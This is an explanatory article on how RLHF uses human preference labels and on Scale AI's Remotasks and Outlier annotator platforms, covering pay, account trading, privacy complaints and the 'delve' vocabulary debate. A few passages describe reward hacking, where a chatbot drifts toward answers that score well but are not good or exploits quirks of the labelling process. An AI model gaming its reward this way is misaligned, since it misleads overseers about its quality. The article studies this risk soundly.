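# Remotasks and Outlier in the debate over who supplies the human feedback in RLHF

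## How human feedback trains chatbots, and where Remotasks and Outlier fit

Remotasks and Outlier are online platforms where people do paid tasks that help train AI systems. Both belong to Scale AI, a San Francisco company that sells training data to AI developers. In some tasks, people read a chatbot's answers and judge which one is better. Developers use such judgments in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a chatbot towards answers its judges would prefer.

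A chatbot trained this way depends on who its judges are and how carefully they judge. So when journalists began to describe pay, quality control and recruitment on the two platforms, critics of the industry and researchers in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend) treated the reporting as evidence about the chatbots themselves. Whether it is good evidence depends partly on how RLHF uses human judgments and partly on whether these platforms supplied them at all.

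### From example answers to a trained chatbot

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of writing to predict what comes next. A model that does this well may still ignore a request or make up facts. RLHF, which researchers first used on simulated robots and Atari games, is one way to reduce these problems. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) became the standard account of RLHF for a general-purpose assistant. The paper, from OpenAI, describes InstructGPT, a version of the GPT-3 language model and a forerunner of ChatGPT.

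Annotators (people paid to write, compare or score model outputs) first wrote example replies to prompts, showing how they thought the model should answer. They wrote some of the prompts themselves, and customers had typed others into OpenAI's test interface. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to imitate these replies, which covered about 13,000 prompts.

Annotators next ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and each pair yields a preference label, which records which of the two answers the annotator ranked higher. OpenAI used the rankings for about 33,000 prompts to train a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the score.

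In the last step the chatbot generates answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No person reads these answers. The 31,000 prompts that OpenAI used here carried no human labels, so whatever the reward model got wrong about human judgment went straight into the chatbot's training. There is one brake. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, the training maximises, in its basic form,

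score(*x*, *y*) − β · log [ π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*) ]

where π is the probability that the chatbot gives that answer, π₀ is the probability that the earlier, imitation-trained model gives it, and β sets how much the difference costs. Without such a penalty, a chatbot under enough pressure tends to drift into answers that score well and are not good.

A small amount of human judgment has a large effect in this procedure. Ouyang and colleagues found that annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The team had about 40 annotators.

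### What a score means

The scores follow a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. If the reward model gives answer A the score *r*(A) and answer B the score *r*(B), then

P(an annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives a probability of about 0.73. Scores of 7 and 6 would give the same probability, because only the difference counts. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), an OpenAI paper on a model that answered questions by browsing the web, compares the scale to Elo ratings, which rank chess players by who beats whom.

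Training uses the formula in reverse, starting with the annotators' choices and looking for the scores that make those choices as probable as possible. If 73 of 100 annotators pick A, the best-fitting difference between the scores is the logarithm of 73/27, or about 1. If only 40 of a different hundred pick A, the difference is the logarithm of 40/60, or about −0.4, and the same algorithm pushes the chatbot towards B. A real reward model generalises across many prompts instead of counting choices on a single pair, but the annotators' choices determine the direction of the push in the same way. The formula has no term for who the annotators were, how long they looked at the answers or what they earned.

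This step discards most of what an annotator notices. Nakano and colleagues had their annotators rate the trustworthiness of references, mark how well the sources supported each claim, and compare the two answers on several counts before giving an overall verdict. A comparison took about ten minutes. The researchers used only the overall verdict in training and merged "much better" with "better", so each comparison was reduced to a preference for one answer, a preference for the other, or a tie.

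### Developer, vendor, annotator

Annotators follow the developer's guidelines on what counts as a better answer, so RLHF doesn't simply copy their tastes. Nakano and colleagues asked annotators to check first whether an answer contained unsupported claims, and then whether it addressed the core question. At OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues had annotators prioritize helpfulness to the user when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness when evaluating the finished models. The same people could therefore rank the same two answers in opposite orders under the two sets of instructions. A customer had usually written the prompt, so annotators also had to infer what that customer wanted.

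Developers often hire a vendor to recruit and manage annotators. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes how the chip maker NVIDIA worked with one vendor, Scale AI, to build a public dataset of rated chatbot answers. Scale wrote about half of the 10,459 prompts, and an NVIDIA model produced four answers to each. Scale also recruited about 200 annotators in the United States. Candidates completed preliminary assignments, including an English check, and then a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample answers. Those who passed rated each answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least two people on Scale's side reviewed every annotation, in addition to automated checks, and NVIDIA then did its own quality control. The finished dataset holds 37,120 rated answers, about a ninth fewer than four per prompt.

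Other developers managed more of this work themselves. Nakano and colleagues gave prospective annotators a paid trial of a few hours and checked their work by hand. They also completed about 100 comparisons themselves and gave the same ones to every annotator to measure how often annotators agreed with researchers (74% of the time, counting a tie against a definite choice as half an agreement). Ouyang and colleagues screened candidates with a test and answered their questions in a shared chat room. These conditions are quite different from those on an open platform with hundreds of thousands of members, so findings from one setting may not apply to the other.

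### Remotasks and Outlier

Scale began in 2016, and much of its early business was labelling images and laser scans for companies building self-driving cars. Workers drew boxes around objects such as pedestrians and parked vans so that neural networks could learn to find them. Remotasks, which Scale opened in 2017, supplied workers for this in many countries.

Scale AI's statement *Scale and Remotasks* (September 2023) describes Remotasks as the company's global platform for "flexible, gig-based data annotation work". Scale says it runs the platform under a separate name to protect customer confidentiality. The supply of tasks varies with customer demand, and according to Scale, most workers are part-time or use the platform to supplement a main income. Scale also says its economists review pay rates every quarter against local costs such as rent, healthcare and transport. Wang and colleagues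 add that the rate depends on the project and the skills it requires, and that Scale lists it on the platform. Annotators therefore see a rate that Scale has set for the project and region, and take tasks for as long as they are available.

The same statement cites an anonymous survey of more than 5,000 Remotasks workers, nearly 75% of whom rated their experience four or five out of five. Scale published the figure in response to what it called "misunderstandings and mischaracterizations", without saying how it chose the workers or how many declined to answer. Journalists who interviewed workers heard a lot about disputed and missing pay.

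Chatbots changed the kind of person Scale needed. Almost anyone patient can draw a box around a van, but an annotator needs to know the subject to judge whether a proof holds or a program runs. In early research at OpenAI, most of the annotators whom Nakano and colleagues hired already had at least an undergraduate degree, because the comparisons were hard. Scale launched Outlier around 2023 for work on language models, and recruited graduates, programmers and specialists in various subjects and languages. *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, published by the European privacy group noyb on 27 October 2026, lists writing prompts and ranking answers among Outlier's tasks. Ranking answers is the second step of RLHF.

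noyb puts Outlier's workforce at more than 900,000 freelancers, and Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you're working on?* (2026) gives 900,000. Both appeared on the day noyb filed complaints against Scale with European regulators, so they are probably not independent counts, and neither separates people who work every week from people who once opened an account. Ownership is a simpler matter. Meta, itself a developer of chatbots, owns 49% of Scale, according to a Reuters report that Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026) relays.

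noyb names Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Google, Anthropic and the US government as Outlier's best-known customers, and Reuters named Meta, OpenAI and Google. noyb is in a dispute with Scale, and *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Scale rejected the allegations the next day. For the companies on its list, noyb links to press articles, including one about a leaked Scale database. These articles are decent evidence that the companies have bought work from Scale at some time, but they don't establish that each is a customer now or that any of them bought preference labels.

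### What the documents establish

The oldest documentary link comes from OpenAI. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), one of the first papers to apply RLHF to a language model, states, "We use Scale AI to collect labels." OpenAI's software sent Scale a piece of text with four possible continuations, and Scale's system returned the number of the one a person had picked. Scale's annotators worked from written instructions and about 100 example comparisons made by OpenAI's researchers.

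The researchers were already uneasy about this arrangement. Many of the pairs had no clearly right answer, and people disagreed about them so often that it was hard for Scale to tell a careless annotator from one with a different opinion. The researchers also called it "perilous" to have Scale's annotators evaluate a model that Scale's annotators had trained. A good result would show that the model had learned to please those people, possibly by exploiting quirks of the labelling process.

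Three years later Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had hired their team of about 40 "on Upwork", a general marketplace for freelancers, "and through ScaleAI". Scale therefore supplied some of the people whose rankings trained InstructGPT, but how many is unclear because the researchers give one total for both sources. To test whether the result depended on those particular people, they hired a second group who had produced no training data. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first did. This is a useful check against the model fitting the preferences of a few individuals, but the second group came from the same vendors, so it cannot rule out preferences shared by the vendors' recruits.

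Scale did not supply all of OpenAI's human feedback in these years, and the people giving it changed from project to project. For WebGPT, ten freelancers from Upwork supplied about a quarter of the data, and 46 people from Surge AI, a competitor of Scale, supplied the rest. Five people accounted for around half of the data.

Unlike the material above, the HelpSteer paper mentions Remotasks by name. In its ethics statement, Wang and colleagues write that annotators could raise concerns with Scale and that "the Remotasks support team" reviewed them. This links the platform's staff to people who were judging chatbot answers in 2023. But the annotators scored each answer separately instead of comparing answers, and NVIDIA collected the scores for SteerLM, a training method that Wang and colleagues present as an alternative to RLHF. The paper therefore shows Remotasks supporting human feedback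 on chatbots, a slightly wider category than RLHF.

Scale supplied preference labels for RLHF at OpenAI, and Remotasks staff managed people who rated chatbot answers for NVIDIA. Scale's 2023 statement suggests a connection between its RLHF work and Remotasks, since it describes RLHF as critical to its work while explaining the platform. noyb's description of Outlier's tasks explicitly includes ranking answers. Given this evidence, it would be surprising if neither platform had produced preference labels for commercial chatbots, but outsiders cannot trace a label from a worker on either platform to a particular product.

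Developers of commercial models rarely disclose which vendors they used, for which model, and for what share of the data. For example, Wang and colleagues list the training data for Llama 2 Chat, which Meta released in 2023, as 27,540 example answers and 1.4 million comparisons, all of them private. Scale's promise of confidentiality to its customers also limits what is public. Claims that Remotasks or Outlier workers shaped a particular chatbot therefore rely heavily on interviews with workers and leaked files.

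## What reporting on the two platforms documented

Much of the early reporting on Remotasks concerned people who labelled images, for example by drawing boxes around pedestrians. Their pay and treatment matter in their own right, but this work does not teach chatbots about human preferences. An investigation is relevant to RLHF only to the extent that the workers it interviewed wrote or judged text for language models. The two best-known articles from 2023 cover both kinds of work.

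### Remotasks in 2023

For *AI Is a Lot of Work*, the journalist Josh Dzieza (2023) interviewed more than two dozen annotators at several vendors over six months. The Verge and New York magazine jointly published the article that June. Roughly equal numbers of the annotators did routine labelling and chatbot training.

Dzieza's reporting on Kenya is mostly about image annotation. A man he calls Joe ran training camps for Remotasks in Nairobi, teaching 50 recruits every two weeks to sort clothes in selfies or draw squares around motorcycles in laser scans. Kenyan annotators said the platform paid about $5 to $10 an hour when it arrived, but $1 to $3 by early 2023. Annotators in the United States generally earned $10 to $25. Former Scale employees told Dzieza that rates worked somewhat like surge pricing, changing with how many annotators were available and how fast a customer needed the data.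 Scale's spokesperson pointed to pay analyses by the company's economists.

The clearest case of RLHF is that of a Texas woman whom Dzieza calls Anna. She passed an entrance exam for Remotasks and joined about 1,500 people on a project code-named Dolphin. For about $14 an hour, plus bonuses for high productivity, she talked to a chatbot and picked the better of its two replies each time. Unlike the annotators on NVIDIA's dataset, she was producing preference labels. She later discovered that the chatbot was Google DeepMind's Sparrow.

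She often had to choose between two answers that were both badly wrong, and her label recorded only which was less bad. Since a reward model learns from differences between scores, that comparison alone could not train it to score both answers as bad. The project let her partly correct for this by writing a better answer when both were poor, which she did about half the time.

Victor, who joined Remotasks as a student in Nairobi, probably worked on ChatGPT for about $3 an hour. Dzieza infers this from task instructions nearly identical to OpenAI's. The inference is reasonable, though another developer could have borrowed the instructions.

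Two months later, The Washington Post's *Behind the AI boom, an army of overseas workers in 'digital sweatshops'* (2023) reported on Remotasks in the Philippines, where former employees estimated that at least 10,000 people worked on the platform. All but two of the 36 current and former freelancers the Post interviewed said the platform had delayed, reduced or cancelled payments for finished tasks. One woman spent four hours on a task that should have earned her $2 but received 30 cents. A former employee of Scale's Philippine subsidiary said pay on some projects fell from $10 a task to less than one cent in 2021, around the time Remotasks expanded to India and Venezuela.

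People with a grievance are more likely to talk to a reporter, so 34 out of 36 is not an estimate for the whole platform. The internal messages are stronger evidence. The Post gained access to the platform's messaging system in July 2023 and found that supervisors commonly announced late or missing payments, on some projects several times in a month, although Scale's spokesperson called payment delays "exceedingly rare". Scale published its statement on Remotasks, with the survey of satisfied workers, ten days after the article. The survey doesn't contradict the messages, because someone can like flexible work and still sometimes lose pay.

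The Filipino workers labelled street scenes and pictures of celebrities and edited text for language models. The Post does not report how many did each kind of work, and none of the workers it quotes describes ranking a chatbot's answers. The review system might carry over to chatbot work. Workers said that several levels of reviewers checked a finished project before teams in the United States evaluated it. After a rejection, a worker might have to redo the task, accept as little as 2% of the original payment, or get nothing.

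Under rules like these, an annotator's safest choice is the label the reviewer probably expects. That does little harm when the task is to mark where a van ends, but a preference label should record the annotator's own judgment under the guidelines, not a guess at the reviewer's opinion. This is only a risk, because the Post's evidence doesn't establish that Scale applied the same rules to preference labels.

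### The withdrawal from Kenya

Remotasks stopped operating in Kenya on 8 March 2024. *Popular online gig site Remotasks ceases Kenyan operations* (Wanga, 2024) quotes the email to workers, which gave no specific reason and promised payment for completed work. Jon Gold wrote in Computerworld that, according to the news site Rest of World, Scale had also cut off workers in Nigeria and Pakistan that month. *Impact of Remotasks' Closure on Kenyan Workers* (Okinyi, 2024), a collection of interviews by a former Remotasks worker, reports that thousands of accounts were closed across African countries.

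Scale and former workers disagree about whether it paid everyone. Former workers told CBS News that they had sometimes gone unpaid, and one of them, Ephantus Kanyugi, said that the company would close an account just before payday and cite a policy violation. Scale told CBS that it had paid for work done "in line with our community guidelines". It told AFP that workers had received payment for all completed tasks, and said it had closed accounts for breaches of its internal rules. The statement to AFP is broader, since the one to CBS could be true even if Scale had refused to pay for some completed work. AFP reported in October 2025 that a Kenyan association of data labellers was considering legal action.

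The withdrawal also shows how quickly a platform's workforce can change. Joe had heard in late 2022 that tasks were moving from Kenya to Nepal, India and the Philippines, and the remaining work there ended with a single email in March 2024. A description of Remotasks workers in 2023 may therefore be a poor guide to who produced labels a year later.

### Outlier from the inside

In *Heeaal leuke mensen! Haha!*, an article for the weekly De Groene Amsterdammer, the Dutch journalist Jeroen van Bergeijk (2025) describes his several months as an annotator on Outlier. A recruiter had approached him on LinkedIn. He got in by recording a video about his favourite room and passing some multiple-choice language tests, without speaking to a person.

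His first project was called Cypher RLHF. He had to write a prompt in Dutch that referred to Dutch places or customs, read two answers from the model, and say which was better and why. He also graded the answers on seven dimensions, including truthfulness, harmfulness and long-windedness, and justified each grade. The instructions ran to dozens of pages and included decision trees. The aim was to get the model to make mistakes, the more serious the better, so annotators added awkward conditions to their prompts. In one prompt, he asked for ten vegetarian restaurants in the west of Amsterdam, and the model made up some of the names.

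Outlier paid van Bergeijk $30 an hour if he finished a task within 20 minutes, and half that rate if he took longer. The limit was about twice the time OpenAI's annotators on WebGPT took to make a comparison, but van Bergeijk also had to think up the prompt, and he found that doing the job properly took more than 20 minutes. He writes that he rushed his tasks and often chose the easiest solution. He also used ChatGPT a few times without being penalized, although Outlier forbids it and threatens to remove workers who do it. He received no feedback on his work for the first few months, but his pay arrived on time every week.

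This is the closest the reporting comes to showing that poor working conditions affected preference labels. An experienced writer working on RLHF had a financial reason to rush and says he did. But nobody relabelled his comparisons without rushing to see how many would change. It is also unclear what happened to them afterwards. Scale told De Groene that it checks submissions for accuracy, completeness and legality, so reviewers may have rejected his worst work before any model was trained on it.

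Van Bergeijk believed he was improving ChatGPT because the model responded six times that OpenAI had made it. Scale denied this, and its spokesperson said many models wrongly identify as ChatGPT because their training data contains so much text about it. The explanation is plausible, and it weakens other cases in which annotators identified their employer's customer by asking the chatbot. Anna's case is somewhat stronger, since Sparrow produced a link to DeepMind's website and a DeepMind scientist, Geoffrey Irving, spoke to Dzieza about the pay of Sparrow's annotators.

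The time limit extended beyond one Dutch project. Laura Carrer (2026), in *Sfruttati e sorvegliati*, summarises a report by DiPLab, a research group that studies platform labour, and the collective Reversing.Works. Their 35 interviewees, all in Europe, also described tasks of around 20 minutes and half pay for anyone who overran. Clara, a former Outlier worker, told the Italian outlet IrpiMedia that she also hurried because Outlier releases tasks in batches that many people can see at once, and others would take the remaining tasks if she was slow. DiPLab later worked with noyb on noyb's complaints against Scale, so it is not neutral, but its interviewees describe the same rule as van Bergeijk.

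For AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, two reporters contacted more than 200 data workers on four continents and interviewed over 50 of them in depth. Some worked for Outlier and others for its competitors. Nearly all wrote prompts for language models or evaluated the answers, so the reporting, unlike the Post's, is almost entirely about chatbots.

Unpaid time was the main complaint. A British literature student earned $15 an hour on Outlier, but over three months he spent 12 hours on unpaid training and 36 on paid work, so he averaged about $11 an hour. Other Outlier workers, counting meetings and training, estimated their hourly pay at about $4 in Portugal, less than $5 in the United States and $7 in Germany. These are rough estimates from memory, and pay varied by project. On some projects, workers who exceeded the extra time allowed received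 nothing for the task. A man in India said he earned $20 to $30 for comparing pairs of model answers over about three days, but that Outlier then suspended his account for a policy breach and paid him nothing. Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch but did not answer its specific questions.

Outlier's annotators are often well qualified, despite the pay. Most of DiPLab's interviewees had university degrees, and Nieman Lab found reporters with more than a decade of experience taking Outlier work as journalism jobs became scarce. Van Bergeijk cites a survey of 5,000 European data workers across platforms, by Claartje ter Hoeven of Utrecht University, which found that 73% did the work temporarily or occasionally and about 8% really depended on it financially. The typical problem at Outlier may be that capable people rush, rather than that they cannot do the task.

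### Who is behind an account

The person doing a task may not be the person who signed up. Because Scale pays more in rich countries, an account registered in Spain or Canada is worth money to someone in Kenya. In 2023, Dzieza found that one worker, Victor, was earning double the Kenyan rate by appearing to work from Malaysia, and that others rented proxy servers and bought fake identity documents. Scale was already suspending accounts over disguised locations. It suspended Dzieza's own account, probably because he had used a VPN to see what workers elsewhere saw.

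AlgorithmWatch's reporters tested the trade in accounts themselves for *Scams and Shadow Workers*. One reporter posed as a Spaniard in a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members and let a man with a Kenyan phone number start an Outlier application in the reporter's name, through an internet connection that appeared to come from a Spanish home. The reporter stopped when Outlier asked for photo identification. The reporters also tried to buy a finished account. They paid $70 and then another $30, but the seller demanded $50 more and never delivered the account.

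In a second test they advertised for people to work on an Outlier account for 40% of its earnings. Six Kenyans were interested. One shared images of an Italian account he had worked on, and another showed a Canadian one and said its owner gave him half. A third complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

The reporters never obtained a working account, and some of the sellers were clearly scammers, so the size of the account trade is unknown. Dzieza's interviews and these images make it hard to doubt that the trade exists. Outlier responded that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it investigates suspicious accounts and deactivates them as necessary. A worker in Germany told AlgorithmWatch that the company had begun banning many more people.

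A worker's recorded country can therefore be false, which matters to anyone who uses such records to determine whose preferences a chatbot has learned. How much it matters depends on the task. A mathematician in Nairobi can check a proof as well as one in Toronto, so a client who buys that work through a Canadian account may get good labels. But if the client wants to know which answer sounds natural to Canadians, or how they feel about a political joke, the labels come from the wrong population.

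Some of the judgments may not come from people. One Kenyan annotator, who ran accounts in several countries, told Dzieza he used ChatGPT to get through $10 tasks in minutes. At the time, he was having it rate another chatbot's answers on seven criteria. He said he got high marks for quality. If so, reviewers missed the substitution, and the customer was buying ChatGPT's preferences as human ones.

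### Lawsuits and privacy complaints

Courts and regulators could eventually test some of these accounts. AlgorithmWatch describes three suits in California. One, from October 2024, accuses Scale, Outlier and a staffing firm, HireArt, of dismissing more than 500 workers without the 60 days' notice required by law. In December 2024 Steve McKinney, a former contractor, sued over what he called wage theft. He says that Scale promised him $25 an hour but paid only part of it, and that it wrongly classified its workers as independent contractors. In January 2025 an annotator in San Diego sued over overtime and rest breaks. AlgorithmWatch's 2025 account mentions no ruling in any of the three cases. The allegations about unpaid training and overtime match what its interviewees said, but the cases concern employment law, so a plaintiff could win without showing that any label was wrong.

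noyb's complaints of October 2026 concern privacy. There are five, in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. The group objects to online trackers, repeated identity checks with facial video, and Scale's alleged failure to answer four workers who asked for their data. Scale's defence is that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. As of 3 November, according to Popular AI, regulators had not established any wrongdoing.

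Scale also justifies its checks and monitoring as protection against fraud, and the trade in accounts lends some support to that argument. According to its August 2026 notice, Scale may capture a worker's screen about once a minute on monitored projects, and automated detection can lead to a suspended account or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single image. Workers who refuse monitoring cannot do paid work on those projects. A screenshot every minute might well catch an annotator pasting a task into ChatGPT, but it reveals much less about whether someone read both answers before choosing one.

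## What dataset records and trained models show about whose preferences count

Ouyang and colleagues sent the InstructGPT annotators a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 of the roughly 40 answered. About 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Only one respondent, a Zimbabwean, was African. Each respondent accounts for about five percentage points, and the results don't separate the people Scale supplied from those OpenAI found on Upwork. The researchers cautioned that the group did not represent everyone who would use the model or be affected by it.

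These nationalities roughly match the offshore workforce described in reporting on Remotasks. NVIDIA's records match it much less well. In 2023, HelpSteer's 200 or so annotators all lived in the United States. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a successor dataset with about 1,000 annotators from Scale, again all in the United States. NVIDIA removed non-English prompts because it did not expect these annotators to be able to judge the answers.

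The third dataset in the series is the most informative, because it consists of preference labels and comes with a table of countries. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 40,000 comparisons by over 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Scale supplied the annotators for general questions, science and code, and a second vendor, Translated, supplied those for 13 languages other than English. The table below gives the country shares for Scale's part.

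| Annotators' location | General | Science and maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 57.3% | 58.9% | 25.3% |
| United Kingdom | 16.9% | 17.0% | 3.4% |
| Canada | 10.8% | 10.2% | 6.8% |
| India | 2.8% | 2.5% | 19.9% |
| Egypt | under 0.05% | none | 15.4% |
| Philippines | 3.2% | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| Kenya and Nigeria | none | none | none |

With Australia and New Zealand included, five rich English-speaking countries account for about 89% of the annotators on general questions. Offshore annotators appear mainly in the coding column, where they can often check an answer by running the code. Personal taste probably matters most on the general questions, and Scale's annotators for NVIDIA on those questions lived mostly in the countries whose English already dominates the internet.

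The table is weak evidence about who trained chatbots in 2022 or 2023. It covers one customer's order, and a customer that wanted cheaper labels might have received a very different workforce. It also appears to count annotators instead of labels, and a few people can produce a large part of a dataset, as five did for WebGPT. Some recorded locations may be false. NVIDIA began this collection around August 2024, five months after Scale stopped work in Kenya and reportedly also in Nigeria and Pakistan, which would explain why none of the three appears in Scale's columns.

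Vendors can differ in more than where their annotators live. Scale's annotators tended to call one answer "better", while Translated's verdicts clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale may train people, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgments. Alternatively, they suggest, the multilingual prompts may have been easier and the answers closer in quality. Those prompts came from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared by April 2023, when models were weaker and people may have asked less of them.

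Neither explanation fits all of NVIDIA's data. The coding prompts came from the same collection of conversations, but annotators expressed strong preferences on them, although it is easier to be sure about a program that crashes than about a clumsy paragraph. Earlier preference labels for HelpSteer2 also clustered near a tie, and Scale had supplied the annotators who rated that dataset. Whatever the cause, NVIDIA excluded comparisons that averaged to a tie when training its reward model, so a vendor whose annotators hedge contributes fewer comparisons to the training.

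### The dispute over "delve"

The best-known attempt to trace a chatbot's habits to its annotators concerns the word "delve". In April 2024 the investor Paul Graham tweeted that the word was a sign that ChatGPT had written a text. Many Nigerians replied that they had learned such words at school and had always used them in formal writing. Alex Hern of The Guardian then suggested that the word came from annotators, because AI companies send annotation to countries such as Nigeria, where people have excellent English and wages are low. Willison (2024) summarised this explanation on his blog. Hern thought that the annotators had passed on their own vocabulary, so that the chatbot "writes slightly like an African". *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (Ugwuanyi, 2026) quotes and criticises this passage.

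Hern is right only if Nigerians use "delve" more than other English speakers do and enough of them worked on ChatGPT to affect its word choice. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, checked the first condition using 21 words they had identified, including "delve", that ChatGPT overuses and that had recently spread in medical abstracts. They searched for the words in the International Corpus of English, a collection of texts from different countries, and did not find them to be especially common in any national variety.

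That check could easily have missed a real difference, since most of the national samples contain only about a million words. Ugwuanyi used a much larger news corpus, in which "delve into" appeared about 1.5 times per million words before ChatGPT, so a million-word sample would contain one or two examples at that rate. In the news corpus, the phrase is most common in Asian varieties of English, such as those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, and neither Nigeria nor Ghana is near the top. This is decent evidence against Hern, though he was writing about business English, which may differ from newspaper English.

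The number of Nigerian annotators is unknown. InstructGPT's survey included one African, but OpenAI has not published a similar survey for ChatGPT.

Even if Hern was wrong about Nigeria, annotators somewhere might have favoured such words. In their first experiment, Juzek and Ward showed 201 people in India pairs of short abstracts, with at least three of the overused words in one abstract of each pair. The participants slightly preferred the abstracts without the words, but the difference could have been chance. They most clearly rejected abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they already associated it with AI. Juzek and Ward considered the result inconclusive, partly because they had forced ChatGPT to insert the words, which sometimes made the abstract worse.

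Juzek and Ward's second attempt, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), was better designed. They compared two versions of a small Llama model released by Meta, a base version and one with further training that included human preferences. They gave both versions the first halves of nearly 10,000 medical abstracts from 2020 and asked for the rest. The fully trained version used "nuanced" about 51 times per million words, compared with 0.6 times for the base version. Almost every word that the trained version used more often than the base version was also more common in its text than in the real abstracts.

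The researchers then had the trained model write hundreds of versions of the same abstracts. For 30 abstracts, they paired a version containing many of the favoured words with one of similar length containing few. They excluded versions with "delve" or other notorious examples. About 400 people, 90% of them in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia, chose between the versions. After the researchers discarded careless and implausibly fast work, 4,039 choices remained, and 52.4% went to the version with more of the favoured words.

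A preference of 52.4% sounds too weak to change how a chatbot writes, but training can amplify it. By the Bradley–Terry formula, it corresponds to a difference in score of log(0.524/0.476), or about 0.096. A chatbot that balanced the score perfectly against the penalty for change, weighted by β, would give each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(*y* | *x*) · e^(score(*x*, *y*)/β)

so a score advantage of 0.096 multiplies the odds of the wordier version by e^(0.096/β). With β at 0.05 this is a factor of about 7, and at 0.02 about 120. Real training usually stops short of the ideal, and a reward model might not detect such a faint preference at all. Still, the arithmetic shows how annotators could cause a habit that none of them would notice in their own choices.

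The experiment cannot establish that the annotators' origin was responsible for their choices, because it had no American or British group for comparison. Juzek and Ward leave several explanations open, including age, dialect and the task itself. Someone skimming an unfamiliar abstract, for example, might treat an impressive word as a sign of quality. The participants also did not favor all the words. They chose the wordier version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% for the other pairs.

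Later papers differ on how firmly Juzek and Ward attributed the favoured words to preference training. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) cites them for the conclusion that it is the most likely origin, while *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) says they left the question open, which is true of their 2024 paper. In 2025 they went further and wrote that human feedback could be a primary source of the overuse, but that claim is about feedback in general, not about Africans.

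### Whose English and whose opinions

If annotators' backgrounds strongly influenced a chatbot, the effect might appear in which speakers it understands and which opinions it expresses, as well as in its vocabulary. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compared nine open models at different stages of training, from the base model to the finished chatbot.

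One test used transcripts of a game in which a player describes a secret word without using certain other words. The models had to guess the secret word from conversations between American, Indian or Nigerian speakers. The base models did almost equally badly with all three groups. Further training improved results for every group but most for Americans, and the gap between dialects grew from about 1 percentage point to as much as 17. Most of this change came from training on example answers, and much less came from the later training on preferences.

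To compare opinions, the researchers used 245 survey questions answered by people in seven countries and measured how closely each model's answer probabilities matched each country's responses. Llama 2 began 2.5 points closer to Nigerian opinion than to American opinion, but the finished Llama 2 Chat was 3.5 points closer to American opinion. Its agreement with the United States also rose relative to Jordan and China, but hardly changed relative to Germany or Australia. Other models moved in similar directions.

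These results are nearly the opposite of what one would expect if African annotators had given chatbots their outlook. But they are weak evidence about American annotators, because only one of the four finished chatbots, Llama 2 Chat, learned from human preferences. The other three used judgments by GPT-4. Even for Llama 2 Chat, Ryan and colleagues could not separate the effect of the example answers from that of the preferences, because Meta did not release the intermediate version trained only on the examples. The shift towards American opinion may come from the choice of prompts and example answers as much as from anyone's ranking of answers.

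A reward model can have a strong bias that the chatbot trained on its scores does not adopt. The same researchers gave the Starling reward model 554 questions about countries, such as which has the best flag, and had it score answers naming each of 181 countries. For the countries in Gallup's polls, its ranking closely matched Americans' views, with a correlation of 0.93 for the 2017 poll. But the preferences of the chatbot trained on Starling's scores stayed close to those of the base model, probably because such questions rarely came up in training.

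In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) examined seven open reward models, including Starling. She had them score the possible answers to American survey questions on subjects such as politics and religion, converted the scores into probabilities, and compared these with the answers of 60 demographic groups. How well a model matched people overall depended mostly on the model. But the ranking of groups from best to worst matched was fairly consistent across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The best match was with people from the American South with less formal education.

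Such people did not necessarily do the labelling. GPT-4, for example, supplied the judgments behind Starling. A reward model usually starts as a language model, so it may also carry over opinions from the internet text it was first trained on. Elle measures the opinions that the scores favour. This matters to anyone training a chatbot on those scores, but her method cannot show which stage of training the opinions came from.

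### What annotators are for

If someone did show that Filipino and American annotators make different choices, whether that was a problem would depend on what the developer wants from them. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators that developers often conflate.

In the role Coyne calls extension, annotators apply the designers' judgment to more cases than the designers have time for. OpenAI took roughly this view with InstructGPT, whose researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They also favoured candidates who agreed with them, using 75% agreement as a soft cutoff. On this view, a good annotator predicts the researchers' verdict, wherever the annotator lives, and Coyne considers demands for a representative workforce misplaced.

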